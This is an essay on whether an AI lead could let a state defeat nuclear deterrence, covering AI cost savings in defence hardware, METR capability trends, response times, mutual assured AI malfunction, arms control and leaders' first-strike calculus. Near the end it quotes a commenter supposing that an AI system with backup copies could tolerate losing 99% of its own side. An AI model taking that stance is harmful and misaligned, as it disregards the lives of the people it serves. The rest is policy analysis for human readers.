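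He expects the largest savings on defence products, whose makers spend heavily on paperwork and on staff with security clearances. He argues that an AI system needs clearance only once. The savings depend on whether governments accept the AI's documents and checks, and governments could also reduce the paperwork without AI. His other evidence is an index by the computer scientist Edward Felten and colleagues that puts aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, about level with real estate. The index measures how far AI's abilities overlap with the work people do in an industry, not how much cheaper the product would become.

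A three- to sixfold saving from AI is easier to defend than a tenfold one. Mass production and better management could bring the total saving to tenfold or more, especially for equipment that governments now buy in small numbers, but the rival could make those savings too.

### Why hardware takes longer than software

Making one part of a project faster helps only as much as that part matters to the whole. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a fraction a of the work by a factor k, the whole project goes faster by:

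speed-up = 1 / (1 − a + a/k)

A hypothetical ten-year programme might spend six years on design, then four on testing and factory construction. If AI made the design work ten times faster, the programme would take 4.6 years, and it would still take four if the design took no time.

The parts of a system that AI does not make much cheaper also limit how far its total cost can fall. Each American ground-based interceptor sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for manual labour and materials, and Pimpale does not expect AI to reduce that cost much. Interceptor and silo together cost about $91 million today. Cutting the interceptor's cost more than 20-fold, to $3 million, would bring the total down to $24 million, a less than fourfold reduction. He proposes housing several cheap interceptors together so that they share the cost of construction.

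Testing is hard to shorten because engineers need a minimum number of results. To show with 95% confidence that an interceptor works at least 90% of the time, they would need 29 successes in a row, which is more intercept tests than the United States carried out in 25 years. Cheaper interceptors would make each test cheaper, and AI could help engineers learn more from each one. But simulations could replace test flights only if they were accurate enough, and engineers need flights to check their accuracy.

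Factories and launch sites also limit how fast a state could deploy interceptors. To put 100,000 in orbit within three years, it would have to build about 91 a day. If each weighed one tonne, which is Pimpale's figure, a rocket that could lift 100 tonnes would have to fly about once a day throughout. The constellation would be roughly ten times the size of Starlink, SpaceX's network of communications satellites.

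Pimpale calls the move from a design to mass production the main technical uncertainty in missile defence. Factories depend heavily on tacit knowledge, the skills that workers learn on the job and rarely write down, so an AI system trained on text may lack it. This knowledge can be slow to transfer, as it is in chip-making. The Taiwanese company TSMC is already building plants in Arizona, but Pimpale thinks the United States would probably have no new supply of advanced chips for several years if it lost the plants in Taiwan.

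Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gives a reason to worry less about such bottlenecks (*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, 2026). He considers an economy in which machines can do 19 out of every 20 tasks. The people freed from those 19 could all do the remaining one, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. This is a good answer to a shortage of labour, but it does not help with steps that have to happen in order, because extra workers cannot analyse a test flight before it takes place. Former accountants would also need time to learn what experienced welders know.

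### What the evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows

The best evidence on AI's progress concerns software. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

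Pimpale expected that in the early 2030s models would complete tasks lasting several days. The 27-hour horizon is more than three working days, so on checkable software tasks, with a success rate of only 50%, models have reached this level years earlier than expected. If the trend continued for another three years, the horizon would double ten times, to about 14 years of full-time work.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. But the precise horizons are uncertain. They could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if there is a systematic error in the estimates of how long people take to do the tasks. At the current rate, that is about four months of progress, which hardly matters for a forecast about the 2030s.

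AI also seems to be speeding up AI research itself. METR estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, were surprised enough by this to bring their forecasts forward. They now expect that sometime in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Outsiders cannot check METR's estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

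Other tests show smaller gains. In METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. That is a 1.8-fold gain from one model to another on a single software task. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found a substantial improvement on tasks whose results can be checked, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully.

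The models do worse on work that calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of their designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

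None of these tests involved designing a rocket or a radar. For hardware, Pimpale points out that Anthropic is training its models on electrical engineering and demonstrated 3D modelling when it launched Fable 5. This shows that AI companies want to automate engineering, but not how much time the models save engineers. He also acknowledges that current models have poor vision and often make mistakes about physical objects. He attributes this to a lack of training data, since people seldom write down everyday physical reasoning, and expects companies to commission the data once it becomes valuable.

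He expects progress in hardware because a comparison across fields suggests that AI's abilities have improved at similar rates even where their levels differ. If that continues, even a large gap in ability would mean only a short delay. For example, if the tasks a model can do in hardware design are a hundredth as long as those it can do in software, and that length doubles every 3.6 months, hardware would be about two years behind.

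But the rates may not stay similar. Companies have made their fastest recent gains with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. This works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warns that it may not extend to other work. Parts of hardware design are similar, because a simulator can check whether a circuit should work. Engineers find out much more slowly whether a new sensor survives a launch and performs in orbit.

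Pimpale set his scenario between 2032 and 2038, in a world where AI can do most programming and almost all low-expertise office work. AI may be able to do most programming much sooner, since Binder reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. This is a reason to expect AI that can design software and run simulations sooner, but it gives much less reason to think a state could have the finished satellites and interceptors sooner.

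### Superintelligence and an industrial explosion

Some writers expect AI to do far more than make known equipment cheaper. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade and produce completely new kinds of weapons and defences, including "impenetrable missile defense". If that is right, the limits on today's sensors and interceptors are a poor guide to what a leading state could do.

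The claim is hard to assess because it concerns inventions that nobody has described. It is a good reason to be less confident in forecasts that submarines will stay hidden for decades, because those forecasts consider only sensors that people have thought of. But new inventions would have to obey the laws of physics, and the state would have to build and test them before relying on them in a nuclear attack.

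Binder makes a more concrete argument that does not depend on new inventions. He assumes only that AI will be able to do the mental work people do at a competitive cost. Such a system could also control robots, which could build more robots. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in about six weeks.

To estimate how fast such an economy could grow, Binder uses US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today, a country that builds more factories soon runs out of people to work in them, so it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces. An automated economy could invest nearly all its output in growth. Binder calculates that its output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction delays. If it reinvested only half its output,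 that output would double every 20 months.

Growth on that scale would remove many of the limits on factories and launch sites, but not immediately. Binder expects the economy's first doubling to take several years, because it would start with few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. He also expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors compete for machinery and construction workers. A government trying to build thousands of satellites in those years would compete for the same machinery, so its costs might rise just when Pimpale expects them to fall.

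Binder also says that current systems are not close to the kind of AI he assumes, and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. If such AI arrives, a larger industrial base would help most with tasks that require many machines, such as filling low orbit with interceptors or the oceans with drones.

### Geist's argument about deception

AI can help the side that is hiding as well as the side that is searching. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, makes this argument in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises his argument as being that AI may make military deception more effective, rather than give commanders a perfect view of the battlefield, and so allow nuclear deterrence to hold.

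Geist calls the means of doing this "fog-of-war machines". Karadeniz (2025), in a review of Geist's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes them as systems that combine several kinds of deception, including AI-generated fakes, false signals and tricks that fool radar. Geist also argues that no attacker could achieve total awareness, because there are limits to what anyone can work out from uncertain evidence. If a rival has planted some of the data, collecting more may only make the attacker more confident in a false picture, which fits the title of Herbert Lin's review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025).

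Deception favours the threatened state, which only needs to leave the attacker unsure about a few submarines or launchers. Decoys can also cancel the savings from AI. If the defence fires a $100,000 interceptor at a $10,000 balloon, the cost-exchange ratio is again ten to one against it, as it was when the interceptor cost $10 million and the missile $1 million.

However, a state that was behind in AI would be creating its deceptions with worse AI than the attacker used to see through them. A new model might detect radio traffic faked by an old one, and the threatened state might not know its deception had failed. Simpler methods, such as metal nets over roads and balloon decoys in space, are less exposed to this problem. Geist's argument is therefore strongest when both sides have similar AI or when the deception relies on physics.

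### Why the lead matters more than the level

Better AI does not change the balance if both sides have it. If AI made everything ten times cheaper for both states in Pimpale's example, the interceptor would cost $1 million and the missile $100,000, so the ratio would still be ten to one against the defence. The attacker gains only if its costs fall further or sooner than its rival's. Pimpale therefore treats the gap between the two states as the most important variable.

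He put the American lead over China at about seven months and thought it could easily reverse. At the current rate of progress measured by METR, seven months is nearly two doublings, so the leader's models could handle tasks almost four times as long. But Pimpale allows three to five years to build the missile defence. If the lag stayed the same, the rival would have AI at least as good as the leader's starting models for most of that period. The lead would probably have to grow before it could support a disarming strike.

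A state's lead in AI could grow if AI helps to improve AI, since the state with the better models would then improve them faster. Suppose the leader's research ran at twice its old pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic, while the rival's did not speed up. After a year, a seven-month lead would grow to 19 months, measured at the old pace. If both sides doubled their pace, the gap in progress would not change.

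Pimpale also thinks the leading laboratories have similar abilities today largely because researchers move between them and take secrets with them. A government that treated AI as a matter of national security could stop much of that. For now, ideas spread fast. After OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, the same method soon appeared in the next Claude and Gemini models and in R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anthropic has also reported that three Chinese companies tried to copy Claude's behaviour by training their own models on its outputs.

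Faster economic growth would make a lead of a given length more valuable. If two economies follow the same path and double every T years, one that is L years ahead is 2^(L/T) times as large as the other. With a one-year lead, the leader's output is about 1.2 times the follower's if doubling takes four years, twice as large if it takes one year, and 16 times as large if it takes three months. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* examines whether the leader in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage this way, without attacking anyone. One of its two arguments is that growth would become superexponential, meaning each doubling would take less time than the one before.

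Binder calculates that a two-year head start would give a country four times its rival's production, which is correct once output doubles every year. The advantage would be much smaller in the first few years. While electricity generation still took four years to double, a two-year lead would mean only about 1.4 times as much electricity.

A state can lead in AI without leading in industry. Pimpale thinks slower progress in AI would favour China, because China has more industrial capacity for building chips and powering data centres. If factories limit how fast a state can build satellites and interceptors, the country with the best models may not finish first. Russia has neither a significant AI industry nor the ability to make its own advanced chips, and Pimpale expects its armed forces to rely on open-source models several years behind the best. An American lead too short to matter against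 China could therefore be long enough to matter against Russia, but Russia has about seven times as many warheads as China.

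## How a threatened state could respond, and how fast

A lead in AI helps an attacker only if the attacker can turn it into working sensors and interceptors before its rival becomes harder to disarm. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that what matters most is how quickly AI progress becomes a military advantage and how quickly the threatened states adapt. If they adapt too slowly, because AI is advancing very fast or because their own bureaucracies are slow, they pass through what he called windows of vulnerability.

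### Build-up and response times

The table compares the time an attacker would need with the time a rival would need for its main responses.

| Side | Task | Time needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Surveillance that could find submarines | 2 to 4 years | Pimpale's estimate |
| Attacker | Missile defence against a weakened retaliation | 3 to 5 years | Pimpale's estimate |
| Attacker | All the means of a disarming strike | 2 to 5 years after gaining a large enough AI lead | Pimpale's estimate |
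| Rival | Send out submarines and mobile launchers that are ready to move | Days | Rough assumption |
| Rival | Cover launcher routes with nets | Weeks to months | Pimpale's estimate |
| Rival | Build about 350 silos | About 5 years | China's record since 2020 |
| Rival | Double a stockpile of about 300 warheads | 6 or 7 years | China's record since 2019 |
| Rival | Build a new submarine | 5 to 7 years | Pimpale's estimate |

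Five of the eight figures are one author's guesses, mostly about equipment that does not exist yet. Real dispersal times are secret, and they vary. A submarine under repair, for example, cannot sail. Pimpale's three estimates for the attacker are also not quite consistent. If missile defence takes at least three years, a state could be ready in two only if it had started work on the defence before gaining its lead, or was willing to strike without missile defence.

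The rival's delay in noticing matters as much as its speed. Suppose the attacker needs B years to build something, and the rival notices after D years and then needs R years to respond. The rival is vulnerable for:

window = D + R − B

If the result is zero or less, there is no window. If a radar constellation takes three years to build and netting the roads takes three months, the rival is vulnerable only if it fails to notice the project for more than two years and nine months. But if better submarine detection also takes three years to build, and the rival's only answer is a new class of submarine that takes six, it is vulnerable for three years even if both sides start on the same day. In practice, it could operate its existing submarines more cautiously in the meantime.

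Some states have adapted faster than others. The Soviet navy took more than a decade to respond to American tracking of its missile submarines by withdrawing them to bastions, while China built its new silos in about five years. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, argues that deterrence survived the Cold War partly because each new technology arrived slowly enough for rivals to prepare. It predicts that AI will remove that protection by letting a state advance years or decades ahead of its rivals.

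### Dispersing forces

The quickest response is to use existing forces differently. Keeping more submarines at sea and more launchers in the field makes the second condition harder to meet, because the attacker has more hidden weapons to find. China has the most to gain, since all its missile submarines are sometimes in port. If China kept the same share of its six boats at sea as the United States keeps of its 14, it would have three or four on patrol, carrying 36 to 48 warheads.

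Mobile launchers would help a threatened state less than submarines would against a defence with interceptors in orbit. Pimpale points out that each launcher carries only one missile, whereas a submarine can fire a salvo that uses up every interceptor within range. Several launchers firing together from the same area would reduce that difference.

Constant patrols wear out vehicles and crews, give the rival more chances to record how each submarine sounds, and make accidents more likely. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that launchers driving faster to avoid attack would crash more often, and that crews who cut their radio traffic to avoid interception would be harder to control. For China, useful patrols would mean handing warheads to crews in peacetime, which its leaders have mostly avoided.

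### Enlarging the arsenal

If the threatened state builds more weapons, every condition becomes harder for the attacker to meet. The attacker has more targets to hit, and more warheads survive to overwhelm its missile defence. In the worked example, an attack that met all three conditions still left the rival about 30 warheads to launch. If the rival doubled every part of its force and the attacker did equally well against it, about 60 would survive. A defence that could engage 40 warheads and stop 90% of those would then let through about 24 instead of three, eight times as many.

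Silos also use up the attacker's weapons. Aiming two warheads at each of China's 343 silos, loaded or not, would take 686 warheads, nearly two-fifths of all those the United States deploys in peacetime.

A threatened state can deter its rival without matching its numbers. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) notes that China has deterred the United States with about 16% as many warheads. The article compares this with the naval race before the First World War. Between 1908 and 1912, Britain launched 29 large warships and Germany only 17, yet the German fleet remained a threat throughout the war.

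China's expansion is the best current evidence of how fast a state can build. As of January 2025, it had finished or nearly finished around 350 new silos, according to Breaking Defense (2025). That is about 70 a year. Its warhead stockpile has grown more slowly, by about 44 a year if it has only just doubled since 2019, to 620. Growth may have slowed recently, because the Federation of American Scientists' *Chinese Nuclear Weapons, 2025* (2025) already put the stockpile at about 600 in March 2025. Reaching 1,000 warheads by 2030 would take about 95 a year.

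If China added 44 to 95 warheads a year, it would have roughly 130 to 475 more after the three to five years Pimpale allows for building a missile defence. If a first strike destroyed 95% of these additional warheads, between six and 24 would survive. At 12 warheads per submarine, that is between half the load of one Chinese submarine and the full load of two. The attacker might therefore need a noticeably larger defence than it had planned.

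China began building the silos in 2020, so this build-up cannot be a response to an American lead in AI of the kind Pimpale imagines. China's motives remain uncertain. Zhang attributes the growth to China now having to deter the United States, whereas it built its 1980s force against the Soviet Union. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes China's strategy as "assured retaliation", which would require enough weapons to survive a first strike. China would build silos whether it wanted that or parity with the United States, so counting them cannot settle which it wants. The number of missiles China loads, and whether it keeps most warheads in storage, would be better evidence.

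A build-up meant for protection can look like preparation for something worse. In November 2026, President Trump complained on Fox News that China was "going hot and heavy on building nuclear weapons". If the United States built more in reply, China might be no safer than before, despite its larger force.

Pimpale thinks enlarging the arsenal would work at first but might fail later. In his view, past arms races ended when both sides found them too expensive. If AI lowers only the leader's costs, the leader has less reason to stop. He cites the Soviet Union's expansion in the 1980s as a response to American missile defence plans. But the Soviet stockpile had been growing since the 1950s, so missile defence was at most one of several causes.

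### Raising the alert level

A state can make the first condition harder to meet by keeping its silo missiles ready to launch on warning. China now stores most of its warheads separately from its missiles, and loading them in peacetime would also make the condition harder to meet. Both measures require little new equipment and could be in place long before an attacker finished its satellites.

China may already be moving this way. The estimate of its deployed warheads rose from perhaps 24 in early 2025 to about 34 in 2026, still only 5% of its stockpile. *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026) reported that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute also thought China might be deploying more warheads.

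Keeping missiles ready to launch within minutes makes it more likely that a false alarm will start a war by mistake. A government might also let lower-ranking officers order a launch, in case an attack cut them off from their leaders. That would protect its ability to retaliate but give more people the power to start a war.

Haste also leads to worse decisions. AI Frontiers argues that leaders under pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the early days and then had time to discard them, which a president with ten minutes to decide would not have.

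### Catching up in AI

A threatened state could also try to close the gap in AI. This would affect all three conditions, because it would reduce the attacker's advantage in developing sensors, interceptors and ways around its rival's countermeasures. Catching up requires chips, data centres, electricity and skilled researchers, and the United States is trying to limit China's supply of chips. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions again in November 2026, including on Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was "probably many years behind" in making its own chips.

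Pimpale expects both countries to have fully domestic chip industries by about 2030. If he is right, export controls would slow China mainly before then, several years before his scenario takes place.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a state's own AI industry is the deciding factor. According to the essay, nuclear weapons mostly delay an attack, because an attacker waits as long as it is unsure that a first strike would work. The threatened state can use the delay to strengthen its forces, which makes the attacker less sure and extends the delay, until innovation slows down.

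For this reason, the essay concludes that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent even if it won the race to build human-level AI. China has fewer warheads than Russia, but it could use its own AI to automate its industry and improve its defences. Russia has a much larger arsenal but can barely compete in AI. Unless China or another country supplied it with chips and models, its economy and armed forces would become obsolete, according to the essay, perhaps leading to a political collapse like the Soviet Union's. Smaller nuclear powers are in an even worse position, because they have fewer warheads for a missile defence to stop and often depend on larger countries for supplies.

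Russia might well become poor and isolated without AI, but that would not necessarily disarm it. It could keep its deterrent for a long time by using nets over roads, decoys and cautious submarine patrols, none of which require advanced technology. These measures would help less if the leader in AI quickly invented new kinds of sensor, and Russia would then have few ways to keep up.

A state that expected every other response to fail might turn to what Pimpale calls doomsday weapons, which could do unacceptable harm without a missile. He thinks threatening to use them might deter an attacker. But the weapons would endanger the state's own population, and countries outside the dispute would have good reason to impose sanctions.

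### Open and secret preparation

The attacker can affect how soon its rival responds by choosing what to reveal. If the attacker prepares openly, the rival may give way without a fight. But the rival also learns what it has to counter, and may object even to equipment meant for another purpose. When the United States deployed THAAD, a missile defence system, in South Korea against North Korean missiles, China protested strongly. According to Pimpale, China feared that the system could help distinguish Chinese warheads from decoys.

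Preparing in secret delays the rival's response, but a single leak can end the secrecy. If the chance of exposure were 20% a year, a four-year programme would have about a 41% chance of staying secret. A leak near the end would be especially dangerous because the rival would have little time to respond calmly.

Some parts are also much easier to hide than others. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a state could improve its analysis of the intelligence it already collects without its rivals noticing. Rivals would notice thousands of interceptors going into orbit or sensors spreading across the ocean floor. So an attacker might get better at finding mobile launchers unnoticed, since that depends heavily on analysis, while its missile defence remained visible. The attacker needs both, and a rival that saw the defence being built could respond without knowing about the improved analysis.

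### How fear alone can cause instability

Governments act on what they expect a rival to be able to do, so fear of a disarming strike could be dangerous even if no state ever became capable of one. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* illustrates this with an imagined Cold War in which the United States obtained a finished intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. The Americans would have been tempted to strike before the Soviet Union could diversify its forces, and the Soviets would have been tempted to strike first.

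The same reasoning applies to a state that expects to lose its ability to retaliate in a few years. It has more reason to use force, or to threaten it, while its arsenal still works. An all-out attack on a leading state that has nuclear weapons would be suicidal, so more limited action seems more likely. Pimpale expects frightened states to build more weapons, rely more on launch on warning, challenge one another's satellites, and target the AI and chip industries. Any of these steps could start the war the state hoped to prevent.

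Such fears can be wrong. In the 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had moved ahead in bombers and then in missiles. Both beliefs were false, but AI Frontiers argues that they contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis. A rival's AI would be even easier to misjudge, because analysts can count bombers but have no agreed way to measure how much a secret model would add to a military campaign.

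### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues described how fear of a rival's AI could be stabilising. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain a decisive lead in AI, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. Knowing this, states would see nothing to gain by trying. According to Pimpale's summary, states that interfere with one another's projects all make slower progress, and Hendrycks and colleagues think this arrangement could be stable.

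MAIM would act before the attacker meets the three conditions. It could stop the attacker from gaining the lead it needs to build its sensors and interceptors cheaply, but it would not protect the submarines or silos themselves.

The main criticism is that it is unclear when a state should act. A missile launch is unmistakable, but an AI project advances gradually, often in secret, and experts disagree about how to measure its progress. A rival that acts too early may start a conflict over an ordinary commercial model, but if it waits too long, the leader may already have the designs it wanted. Pimpale notes that trained models are relatively cheap to run, so stopping new training would not take away what the leader already had. Stopping training would not help at all once the leader had built its satellites and interceptors.

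A physical attack on a data centre near a capital could also cause escalation, because it could look like an attempt to kill the country's leaders at the start of a nuclear war. Pimpale recommends building important AI facilities away from capitals to reduce that risk. He also thinks mutual interference might eventually make an agreement possible, because the state in the lead could slow its AI work in return for being left alone.

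### What arms control could limit

A treaty could address each condition to some extent, but some limits would be much easier to verify than others. Satellites can count silos and submarines, for example. Orbital interceptors are promising candidates for a limit because an attacker would need thousands of them and could hardly hide them all. Limiting them would prevent an attacker from meeting the third condition. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty set a precedent by restricting American and Soviet missile defences from 1972 until the United States withdrew in 2002.

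Surveillance satellites are harder to limit because they have many peaceful uses. Pimpale recommends developing ways to inspect suspicious satellites and large constellations before the need becomes urgent. Limits on software that analyses submarine recordings would be almost impossible to verify. Limits on AI in general fall somewhere between these two in difficulty. Inspectors could monitor a developer's use of computing power more easily than its models' abilities, although the abilities are what matter militarily.

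Better AI might also help a cheating state hide its violations. Pimpale suggests AI inspectors that could examine secret facilities, report whether they found a violation, and then have their memories erased. This would work only if each side trusted that the other had not tampered with the inspector, and the state with weaker AI would find this hardest to check.

Even with verification, states would still face a commitment problem. Drawing on the political scientist James Fearon's work on why states fight when a bargain would leave both better off, Pimpale argues that the leading state might break a treaty once it had grown stronger. He proposes that the leading state give a guarantee in advance. For example, if it violated the terms, its rival could receive some of the leading state's older missile designs or a copy of an AI model.

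A leading state might not want a treaty. If it expects its advantage to grow, it can wait and demand more later. Pimpale therefore expects any deal to look unfair to the weaker state, which might have to give up natural resources, trade barriers or future claims in space. He still advises the weaker state to accept, arguing that later terms would be worse. That advice depends on the gap continuing to widen. A state confident that it could keep its submarines and launchers hidden would have much less reason to accept such a deal.

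There is currently little arms control to build on. New START expired in February 2026, and President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep observing its central limits while the two sides worked on a replacement, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a "new era" of arms control that would include China. By December, no negotiations had begun with Russia or China.

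On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement included no steps towards limits. Trump said that when he asks China to stop building, it asks whether the United States would cut 2,000 weapons. He called that "a hard thing". The cut would leave about 1,700 American warheads in the stockpile, still nearly three times as many as China has.

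Xi gave one modest sign of movement by not repeating China's traditional demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it negotiates. But China and the United States last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have also held talks since 2010, without tangible results. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association proposes that all five freeze the size of their forces and add no warheads to existing missiles and bombers. A freeze would be simpler to negotiate than cuts, but China would have to stop expanding its arsenal while it still has far fewer weapons than the United States.

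The United States and China have gone a little further on military AI. In late 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. In September 2026, Xi and Trump agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work. Even if both countries kept the promise, it would not limit the satellites, sensors or interceptors either could build with AI's help, and a human could still order a disarming strike.

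## Whether a leader would rely on the strike, and what it would win

A state that builds everything a disarming strike requires will gain from it only if its leader trusts the equipment enough to order an attack, or if rivals fear it enough to give way. A rival that lost its nuclear weapons would still have an army, a population and perhaps nuclear-armed allies.

### An operation nobody can rehearse

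Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) argue in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, a version of their *Foreign Affairs* essay, that a first strike would remain a gamble even if AI improved every part of it. Detecting submarines would still be a matter of probability, and they doubt that a state would attack unless it was sure of success. Its armed forces would also have to absorb the new technology and practise thousands of steps without frightening the rival into attacking first.

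A state planning a first strike could test many of the parts separately. A navy can practise following a submarine, and engineers can fire an interceptor at a target. But nobody can try out the whole attack against a real opponent, or safely test a cyber operation on a rival's nuclear command network. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a leader would be launching hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons based on a belief.

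Lalwani asked listeners to imagine officials telling the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. The president might not believe them, because they would also have to be certain that the system had identified every decoy and deception.

A simple calculation shows why this kind of doubt is hard to remove. Suppose analysts put the chance of success at 99%, but there is a one-in-ten chance that they have misunderstood something important about the rival's forces. If they have, the real chance is only 50%. The overall chance of success is then:

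0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 94%

Raising the analysts' 99% to 100% would only bring the overall figure to 95%, because most of the risk comes from the possibility that their analysis is wrong. To reduce that risk, they would need better evidence about the forces the rival is trying to hide. A more capable AI might make fewer mistakes, but the president would need some way to know that it did.

In her summary of the interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, Rodriguez (2026) writes that even a "95% effective" strike would leave the stakes unchanged, because the surviving 5% of the arsenal could still do enormous damage. That 5% would be about 90 of Russia's deployed warheads, or 31 of the warheads in China's whole stockpile, but fewer than two of the roughly 34 warheads that China deploys in peacetime.

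A 95% chance of destroying everything is a different gamble. It means no retaliation 19 times out of 20, and possibly very heavy retaliation the other time.

### When a leader might take the risk

Whether a 95% chance is good enough depends on what the leader expects to happen without an attack. Take a leader who counts only deaths in the home country and compares averages. That leader would prefer to strike if:

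(1 − p)·F < w·W + p·G

The letters stand for the following:

- p is the chance that the strike succeeds completely.
- F is the number of deaths at home if it fails.
- w is the chance that the rival will attack if the leader waits.
- W is the number of deaths at home if the rival does attack.
- G is the number of deaths at home that the leader would accept in return for certain victory.

Suppose a failed strike would lead to 20 million deaths at home and a rival's attack would lead to 100 million. With a 95% chance of success, striking would lead to an average of 1 million deaths at home. The table compares that average with the right-hand side of the formula for three invented leaders.

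| Leader | Cost of striking | Benefit of striking | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees a 0.1% risk of attack and puts no value on victory | 1 million | 0.1 million | 99.5% |
| Sees a 0.1% risk of attack but would accept 2 million deaths for victory | 1 million | 2 million | about 90% |
| Sees a 10% risk of attack and puts no value on victory | 1 million | 10 million | 50% |

Winter-Levy and Lalwani's standard of near-certainty fits a leader who feels safe and has little to gain, but one who expects to be attacked anyway might strike even if the odds of success were no better than 50%. Fear of attack could therefore lead to a first strike more easily than confidence in the technology would.

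The rival can change the calculation by putting its forces on alert and dispersing them. Suppose this cuts the strike's chance of success from 95% to 60%. The frightened leader would then expect to lose 8 million lives by striking, which is still fewer than the 10 million expected from waiting. But if the dispersed forces could also do twice as much damage after a failed strike, the expected loss from striking would rise to 16 million, and waiting would be better.

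Averages probably make an attack look more attractive than it would to a real leader. A 5% chance of losing 20 million people has the same average as a certain loss of 1 million, but many leaders would find the possible catastrophe much worse. Winter-Levy also pointed out that governments know what nuclear war would look like but are very unsure how bad it would be to lose an AI race.

Some governments may accept more damage than others, so a capability that would not tempt one might tempt another. The comments below *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* offer some conjectures about why. The author argues that an authoritarian state would have fewer qualms about sacrifices, while a democratic United States would have to be almost certain of escaping catastrophe. The author also worries that once machines do most of the work, leaders who are safe themselves might take more risks with civilians'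 lives. Another commenter suggests that an AI system with backup copies could tolerate losing 99% of its own side if it could rebuild from the rest.

### How much damage is unacceptable

Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, tried to quantify the damage needed for deterrence. *Rethinking Nuclear Policy* traces the idea of mutual assured destruction to his formula for how much of the Soviet Union the United States should be able to destroy after absorbing a first strike. By 1968 he had settled on a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

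Harold Brown, then Secretary of the Air Force, told a congressional hearing in 1968 that even casualties of 25% might not be enough for deterrence if American casualties were disproportionately higher, according to *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026).

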